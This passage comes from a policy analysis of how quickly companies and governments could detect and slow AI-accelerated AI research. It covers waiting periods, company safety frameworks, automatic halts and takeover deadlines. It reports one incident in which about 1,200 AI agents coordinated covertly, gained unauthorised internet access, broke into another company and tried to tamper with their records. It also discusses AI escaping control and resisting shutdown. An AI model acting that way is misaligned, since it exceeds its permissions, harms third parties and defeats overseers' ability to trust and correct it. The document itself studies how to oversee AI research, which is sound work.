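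| Restore human approval steps | Research leaders | A list of decisions that need approval, and enough qualified reviewers | 1 week | 1–3 months |
| Hold back a successor model | Chief executive | A rule for which models count | 1 day | 1–4 weeks |
| Pause all of a company's AI development | Chief executive and board | Conditions for restarting | Days | 1–2 months |
| Government order | An agency with legal power | A law, and inspectors who can check compliance | 1–4 weeks | 6 months to 2 years |
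| International agreement | Heads of government and legislatures | A draft text and ways to verify compliance | 1–3 months | 2 years or more |

Recent laws show how slowly an unprepared government would act. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect about three months later. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. These intervals exclude the months legislators spent drafting and debating the bills. International agreements take longer. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and is often cited as a quick success, took effect more than 15 months after the first governments signed it.

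### How much each action slows research

A cut in computing power can slow progress less than its size suggests. Cotra's calculation assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. On that assumption, a company that halves its research labour but leaves computing power for experiments unchanged still progresses at √½, or about 71%, of its former speed. It would have to cut research labour by three-quarters to bring the pace multiplier from 2 back to 1, and by 99% to bring it from 10 back to 1. Cutting computing power for experiments by the same proportion as research labour has a much larger effect, since halving both halves the pace.

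Requiring human approval slows research to the speed of the reviewers. If AI systems propose 1,000 experiments a week and 50 reviewers can each assess four properly, only 200 can go ahead. But reviewers under pressure may approve proposals they have not understood. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line, proposed by scientists in 2024, that would bar AI systems from improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. According to the paper, the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Companies could build on current practice, since people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) explains. A company will have fewer people able to resume making those judgments the longer it leaves them to AI.

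Stopping particular experiments is the fastest option but the narrowest, because researchers can move the work elsewhere. It also depends on controls that the AI systems cannot get around. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. An off switch on the same network as such agents might fail when needed.

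### Waiting periods for new models

In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

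Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that legislation start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

A waiting period slows the feedback loop by lengthening each generation. If a generation takes G days and the wait adds w days, the pace falls to G/(G + w) of its previous value. The table assumes that each generation brings one baseline-year of progress and that the wait adds its full length to each generation.

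| Pace multiplier without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

The same wait has a larger effect when generations are short. Under these assumptions, a 90-day wait would keep the pace multiplier below about 4 even if training took no time, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. A waiting period also applies to every new frontier model, so it works even if nobody has noticed an acceleration. The other actions in the first table would do this only if a company or government made them standing rules.

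In practice, the effect would probably be smaller. During the wait, researchers can still use older models, which may be almost as good. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and a series of small updates might never qualify. Each generation could also bring more than one baseline-year of progress.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations and that no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic's policy would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks the actual number of generations left may be far fewer than six.

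The waits could be more valuable if evaluators used them. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its preliminary assessment, which is exactly 14 calendar days. An assessment of that size could finish before a new model began to help build the next one. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic would fit in a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. For the time to be useful, evaluators would need access from the first day, and someone would need the power to extend the wait if the evaluators found a problem.

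In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Anthropic adopted 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90, which suggests that competition limits what a company will do alone.

### What company frameworks promise

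Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links thresholds for automated research to safety measures. The table covers Anthropic's framework of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

| Company | Threshold | Main response |
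|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A doubled pace of progress, plausibly because of AI, or models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Stronger security, comprehensive logs, alignment tests and outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI that helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
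| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use that has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
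| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Even stronger security, and the same safety review |

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold carries the clearest promise to stop, but one of its two tests would detect an acceleration very late. That test requires progress to take a fifth of the usual time, a pace multiplier of roughly 5. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that the pace was sustained, AI would make about 1.25 baseline-years of progress during the wait. The other test, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google's acceleration threshold contains no number, so deciding when AI has crossed it takes more judgment.

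Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives more detail about what follows an alarm. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It would also publish a risk report and have at least one outside expert review it. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within another 30 days. These measures would help overseers understand the situation, but they wouldn't necessarily slow research.

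The policy commits Anthropic to delay development in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model or will soon have one, clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, and Anthropic cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own measures are weaker.

Neither commitment applies in a close race with a less careful competitor. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, but it does not promise one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision. If the case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

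#### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Amodei also rejects a general halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that it would be infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and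 that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Häggström criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer waiting periods alone. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic's argument is stronger against long pauses than short ones. At a pace multiplier of 2, a company that stopped all progress for 14 days would fall behind an equally fast competitor by about four weeks of progress at the baseline speed. That would hurt the company but hardly destroy its ability to do safety research. A year-long pause would put it two years of baseline progress behind. A promise of a short pause, extended only if competitors joined, could therefore have avoided much of the problem Anthropic described.

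The November delay shows that a company can act without a binding promise. But overseers cannot rely on voluntary action when planning, because they don't know whether a company will act or how long it will take to decide.

### What governments could prepare

A government can remove part of the competitive problem by applying the same rule to every company. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues recommend a speed limit on capability growth and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. Delayed data would still limit how well officials could control growth under a speed limit. A shutdown would require less precise information, but officials would have to order it before the headroom ran out.

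Several of the paper's other proposals would shorten particular links in the chain from a change to a response:

- **Embedded auditors:** Independent auditors or government staff would work inside AI companies, much as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at nuclear plants. They could start an investigation without first negotiating access.
- **Ways to pause specific work:** Governments, AI companies and data centre operators would agree on procedures for stopping particular kinds of automated research, so that officials did not have to shut down an entire data centre.
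- **Isolated environments:** Some tests and uses of automated research systems would take place on networks with no outside connection, which would make it harder for AI systems to escape before anyone stopped them.
- **Verification tools:** Companies and countries would be able to check whether others were keeping to an agreed pace. Without such tools, each might continue for fear that the others were cheating.

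Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed law to slow every company except a favoured one. Requiring the government to publish its evidence for each order and giving companies quick access to a court would reduce that danger but could delay action by days or weeks. Lawmakers could instead let an agency order a short halt immediately and require a court to approve any extension.

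The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on thresholds for stronger oversight. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* also aims to develop escalation pathways, or agreed steps for passing a warning to people with more authority. According to the institute, experts broadly agree that systems capable of self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but not on what kind.

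#### Emergency plans

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments maintain emergency plans for extreme AI progress, including a loss of control over AI systems, and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. To save time, a plan would have to name the official who receives the alarm, a deputy with the same powers, and the people at each company and data centre who can carry out an order. It would also have to cover what to do if AI systems have copied themselves elsewhere, since shutting down one company's computers would then not be enough.

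International preparation has barely begun. Amodei notes that the United States has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could let one government warn the other in minutes rather than weeks, but the two would still have to decide what to do and how to check that the other side was doing it.

### Deciding in advance

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a twentieth century that runs ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Technology can speed up, but people cannot think ten times faster, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. Officials can save time during a crisis by making decisions beforehand.

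US stock exchanges have worked this way since the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops automatically across the market when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below its previous closing value.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Automatic halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15 minutes, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
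| 20% | The rest of the trading day |

Nobody has to decide during a panic whether a halt is justified, and everyone knows how long it will last. In March 2020, the 7% limit stopped stock trading on four days, for 15 minutes each time.

A similar trigger for AI research could start with a small, reversible action. For example, a rise in the early measures (the share of research that AI leads and the computing power it uses) could automatically start an outside investigation. If tests of research efficiency confirmed the change, the company would have to freeze the computing power for AI-run research for 14 days. If the pace exceeded an agreed limit, the company would have to wait 60 days before using a new model for research. Each restriction would end on schedule unless a named official extended it.

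#### How much time a trigger saves

An automatic trigger removes only the time people need to decide. If a decision would take three weeks, the trigger saves about 0.12 baseline-years at a pace multiplier of 2 and 0.58 at a multiplier of 10. It doesn't speed up measurement. Exchanges track the S&P 500 second by second, but METR and the public learned of the acceleration at Anthropic about a year after it began. Faster measurement would save much more time than automatic decisions at the current pace, but three weeks of discussion could use up most of the headroom at a much higher pace.

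#### The cost of false alarms

The research time lost to false alarms depends on how often they happen and how long each halt lasts. A company that had one false alarm a year and halted for 14 days would lose about 4% of its research time. If five companies each had one false alarm a year and all had to stop whenever any of them did, each would lose up to 70 days, or 19% of the year. A quick second check would reduce the loss, as it did for healthy students in the college screening model.

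Delaying AI progress also has drawbacks for everyone else. The Noahpinion essay *should we pace ai self improvement* argues that nobody should take slowing AI progress lightly. Chan and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to obey a real one. These drawbacks are a reason to keep automatic halts short, but a weaker reason to have none, because a company can resume its research after a mistaken halt.

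#### Competitors and evasion

People change their behaviour when they expect a halt. In January 2016, China introduced halts in stock trading when the market fell by 5% and 7%. The limits were so close together that many investors appeared to rush to sell before the second halt. On 7 January, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended the system that evening. An AI company that expected a halt could hurry to finish a training run, or start using a new model before its evaluators were ready. Applying the restriction from the date of the measurement instead of the announcement would remove some of the advantage of rushing.

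A trigger that stops only the company that sets it off gives its competitors an advantage and discourages honest measurement. A company could classify AI-led work as human-led, or avoid the tests most likely to show an acceleration. Investors cannot change how the S&P 500 is calculated to avoid a trading halt, but AI companies produce most of the data on how fast they are progressing. Outside auditors would therefore have to take the measurements, or at least check the raw data.

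#### Choosing what sets off the trigger

American exchanges used to halt trading when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. This was a poor measure because they raised the limits much less than the market rose. On 27 October 1997, they halted trading twice, after falls of only about 4.5% and 7%. They switched to percentages the following year.

For AI research, a trigger based on the number of incidents would probably go off constantly. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, and that most of these had caused no known harm. A trigger based on the share of research that AI leads would have halted work at Anthropic in 2026, while one based on pretraining loss would have missed the acceleration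 of 2024.

Even the pace of progress is hard to turn into a fixed rule. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on 8 July, one week before the date that its August risk report covers. It wrote in the July version that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Companies need to be able to correct a bad measure, but if they can do so as they approach the limit, the trigger no longer binds them. An outside body could be required to approve any change, and the old trigger could stay in force for several months before the new one replaced it.

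## Time limits for different speeds of takeoff

At a steady pace, headroom lasts H/m years. Everything from the first detectable sign until an action slows research has to happen within that time.

### The longest delay at a steady pace

The table gives this limit for the four steady scenarios described earlier.

| Headroom in baseline-years | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 | m = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
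| 1 | 6 months | 3 months | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 24 months | 12 months | 21 weeks | 16 weeks |

The lower speeds do not require an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating. One baseline-year of headroom would then last four to six months. If software improvements do cause an explosion, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten do. At an average of more than ten times the baseline pace, the same headroom would last about five weeks or less.

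METR's findings make the higher speeds somewhat more plausible. Davidson points out that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the view that more research labour makes little difference without more chips. Shortages of computing power could still slow research later, and he thinks the evidence for continued acceleration is not overwhelming.

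### When the pace keeps rising

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, suggests that a doubled pace could soon become fourfold and then eightfold. In the halving scenario, each baseline-year of progress takes half as long as the one before, so with no lower limit the first four take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. A detection delay of 9 months therefore allows two baseline-years of progress, a delay of 10.5 months allows three, and a delay of 11.25 months allows four. Overseers who assumed that the pace would stay at 2 would expect four baseline-years to take 24 months, more than twice the 11.25 months they take in this scenario.

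A lost month also uses more baseline-years later in this scenario: 0.17 at the start and 0.67 after nine months.

A minimum generation time eventually stops the acceleration. The table compares no minimum, a four-week minimum and a 13-week minimum. Training a frontier AI system today takes about 13 weeks.

| Baseline-years of progress | No minimum | Minimum of 4 weeks | Minimum of 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
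| 1 | 26 weeks | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 2 | 39 weeks | 39 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 3 | 45.5 weeks | 45.5 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 4 | 48.75 weeks | 49.5 weeks | 65 weeks |
| 10 | Just under 52 weeks | 73.5 weeks | 143 weeks |

With a headroom of one or two baseline-years, neither minimum gives overseers extra time, because the headroom runs out before generations get that short. With four baseline-years, a four-week minimum adds less than a week, but a 13-week minimum adds almost four months.

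The minimum time for an improvement loop depends on what AI is improving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a range from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for inventing a new generation of chipmaking equipment. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the rest of the system improves too.

### Dividing the limit among the links

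The next table shows one way to divide the time, in days, if the headroom is one baseline-year. The checking time is twice the checking interval, so overseers still meet the limit if a change begins just after one check and the next check misses it.

| Link | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 | m = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 56 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis | 28 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Reporting | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
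| Decision | 21 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Action | 28 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Reserve | 42 | 25 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 182 | 91 | 36 | 28 |

The reserve is about a quarter of each limit, which is enough if the true pace is roughly 30% higher than overseers think. That may be too little, because METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 3 at Anthropic. At that pace, the limit is 121 days, but the chain for m = 2 takes 140 days even without its reserve.

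Analysis would have to be much faster than it is now. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic took nearly three times the 28 days available at a pace of 2. METR's ten-business-day assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 would just fit at a pace of 4, but not at a pace of 10.

The indicators would also have to be more precise. In the earlier calculation on noise, each measurement had an error of a quarter of a baseline-year, and weekly checks took 4.2 months to detect a doubled pace. Detecting it within 56 days would require an error of about 0.07 baseline-years, or less than four weeks of progress at the baseline pace. Capability indices are unlikely to be that precise, so overseers would have to rely on measures that change by a large factor, such as the share of research that AI leads.

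### What each speed requires

| Scenario | Checking interval | Main indicators | What people must decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 4 weeks | AI's share of research and its use of computing power, confirmed by a capability index | Who receives the alarm and which actions they can take |
| m = 4 | 1 week | The same early measures, confirmed by tests of research efficiency | Also the thresholds, legal powers and conditions for restarting |
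| m = 10 | 1 day | Automatic records of computing power, research efficiency and training loss | A short automatic halt, which ends unless people extend it |
| m = 13 | 1 day or less | The same automatic records | An automatic halt, which continues until people lift it |
| Halving times | 1 week, then 1 day once a generation takes under three months | All of these, and generation time | Everything, while the pace is still about 2 |

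These requirements also assume one baseline-year of headroom. The time available depends on the ratio of headroom to pace, so a pace of 8 with four baseline-years of headroom allows as much time as a pace of 2 with one.

#### Where deliberation no longer fits

If a group of managers or officials needs three weeks to decide and may use at most a fifth of the headroom doing so, it can decide in time up to a pace multiplier of about 3.5 × H. That is 3.5 for a headroom of one baseline-year, 7 for two and 14 for four. A government with no law in place reaches its limit at a much lower pace. By the earlier estimates, it would need at least six months to issue an order, and even at a pace of 2, AI would make a full baseline-year of progress in that time.

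In the scenario where the time halves with each generation, to a minimum of four weeks, a three-week discussion takes up 12% of a baseline-year in the first generation, 23% in the second, 46% in the third and 75% from the fourth onward. Overseers who want to debate the rules would have to do so in the first six months.

Companies could save time by letting AI systems monitor the research and analyse the results. Cotra told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that people slow research down if they check everything, but if they rely on AI without good reason to trust it, they "hand the AIs the power to take over". Automatic halts based on simple records, such as computing power used, would avoid part of this problem because they need little judgment.

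Negotiations between companies could also take longer than the limits allow. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic has since delayed one training run on its own, but a longer pause might still depend on its rivals. If the companies began negotiating only after an alarm, they would have to agree on terms and ways to check compliance within the time meant for the decision, which is three weeks at a pace of 2.

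### Present delays against the limits

METR's assessment became public about 13 months after the pace of progress at Anthropic changed. Anthropic knew about the change within 9 to 10 months. The table shows how much progress AI would make during these delays in each scenario, using 9.5 months for Anthropic's delay and a four-week minimum for the halving times. For comparison, the last row combines a weekly automatic check with a two-week outside investigation.

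| Detection latency | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 | m = 13 | Halving times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months (public) | 2.2 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| 9.5 months (Anthropic) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| 30 days (weekly check) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

None of these figures includes the response time. At the measured pace of 1.9 times the baseline, the 13 months amount to about 2.1 years of progress at the baseline pace. METR's wider range gives 1.4 to 3.3 years.

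If the headroom had been one baseline-year from October 2025, it would have run out around April 2026, before Anthropic's August report and before METR began its work. A headroom of two baseline-years would have run out at about the time METR published. Anthropic, with its shorter delay, would have had about three months to act, which is long enough for a company to pause its own research but too short for an unprepared government to pass a law. With a headroom of four, the public would have learned of the change about a year before the headroom ran out, if the pace had held.

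### How much headroom there might be

Nobody knows the headroom, but overseers can calculate how much a given delay requires. If the response takes a month after detection, the 13-month public delay requires a headroom of about 2.2 baseline-years at the measured pace, 4.7 at a pace of 4 and 11.7 at a pace of 10. The 30-day detection latency requires about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.6 baseline-years at the same paces. Present practice may therefore be fast enough if the pace stays near 2, depending on the headroom, but at a pace of 10 it would be too slow unless the headroom exceeded a decade of baseline progress.

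#### Estimates from forecasts

Headroom ends at the point of no return, which could pass without anyone noticing. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and distinguishes it from the time when AI has a large physical impact and the time when AI is visibly in charge.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed them up. Overseers could choose the milestone at which they expect a response to stop working and use the time human researchers alone would need to reach it as a rough figure for headroom. The units differ somewhat, because the forecast counts only software improvements, while a baseline-year also includes growth in computing power.

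One candidate for that milestone is an AI system so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Several simple extrapolations in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. At a pace of 1.9, that is about 1.3 to 3.1 baseline-years of progress from the forecast's publication on 10 November 2026. If the pace instead followed the halving times from that date, the same progress would take only about 7 to 11 months.

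Other forecasters disagree about how soon humans could lose control. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential for AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which is one to two baseline-years at a pace of 2. Mowshowitz himself considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

Such forecasts have been far off before. Less than three months before METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues gave a chance of under 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast, to the 1.7-fold speedup from AI that METR's findings imply. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. These errors made the available time look longer than it was, although future errors could make it look shorter.

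#### Evidence that could narrow the range

Experience so far gives a lower limit on headroom. Anthropic could still postpone a training run in late November 2026, so it had apparently kept control of its research through more than two baseline-years of progress since October 2025. Headroom counted from October 2025 was therefore probably more than two baseline-years. This limit rises as long as companies can still stop their own research, but it gives no warning of when they will lose that ability. It would also be wrong if something irreversible, such as the theft of a model, had already happened unnoticed.

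To learn more about the upper end, a company could rehearse a shutdown with each new model while the model tried to keep its work going, and evaluators could record how close it came to succeeding. Rehearsals could also show whether staff can still run the research without AI. For the lower end, companies could check old records to find when each indicator first left its normal trend.

### Harm, adoption and false alarms

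Faster progress does not by itself harm anyone, and METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. The calculation allows for this, because headroom depends on when a response stops working. If more capable AI systems are easy to control, the headroom is large and the deadlines are long. But speed makes control harder. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that capabilities may advance faster than safety research, and that larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful ones.

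A stronger objection is that businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, which would give overseers more time. For some harms, this delay could matter more than anything else in the calculation. Mass unemployment, for example, might occur only after a year of widespread adoption, in which case a limit of five weeks at m = 10 would become about 57 weeks. But adoption adds no time if an AI system escapes control inside the company that built it, or if a foreign state steals the model, which Lifland and colleagues consider a serious danger. A company could also use its best AI systems mainly for research, so the public would see few effects until late. Overseers would need separate deadlines for different harms, and the shortest would determine how fast their monitoring has to be.

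More frequent checks would produce more false alarms, but overseers do not need daily checks at the current pace. At the 2% false-alarm rate used earlier, checking every four weeks would cause about one false alarm every four years, while checking daily would cause about seven a year. If each of the seven halted research for two days while evaluators ran a second test, a company would lose about 15 days of research a year, or 4%. If each halt lasted two weeks, it would lose more than a quarter of the year. Daily monitoring is therefore practical only with a fast second test, which evaluators would have to develop before the pace rose.

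### Faster detection, slower growth or earlier indicators

When AI improves at a steady pace, halving the total delay, halving that pace and doubling the headroom are equally effective at bringing a response within the time limit. They differ in what overseers must give up and in how far overseers can take them.

Faster detection is currently the easiest option, because most of the 13-month delay passed before METR began its assessment. Regular measurements could remove much of that wait without slowing research, but they cannot give overseers more time than the limit itself. With one baseline-year of headroom and progress at 13 times the baseline pace, even instant detection leaves only four weeks to decide and act.

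Slower growth can extend the limit. By the earlier estimate, a 90-day waiting period before companies use new models for research would reduce a pace of 10 to about 2.9, so one baseline-year of headroom would last 18 weeks instead of five. But waiting delays the benefits of AI, and a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors.

Earlier indicators are especially valuable when progress keeps accelerating. In the scenario with halving times, suppose the headroom covers only the first baseline-year, which takes six months, and the baseline-year before it took 12 months. An indicator that moved one baseline-year earlier would add those 12 months. A response that still worked one baseline-year later would add only three, because AI would be progressing much faster by then.

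Anthropic's code output per engineer may have been an early sign. Anthropic reports that it was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started to run code itself, and rose more steeply in 2026. The first rise may have come before October 2025, when capability scores began to climb faster. Code output is too crude a measure to have justified a halt, but the rise could have justified an outside investigation in 2025, up to a year before METR began its own.
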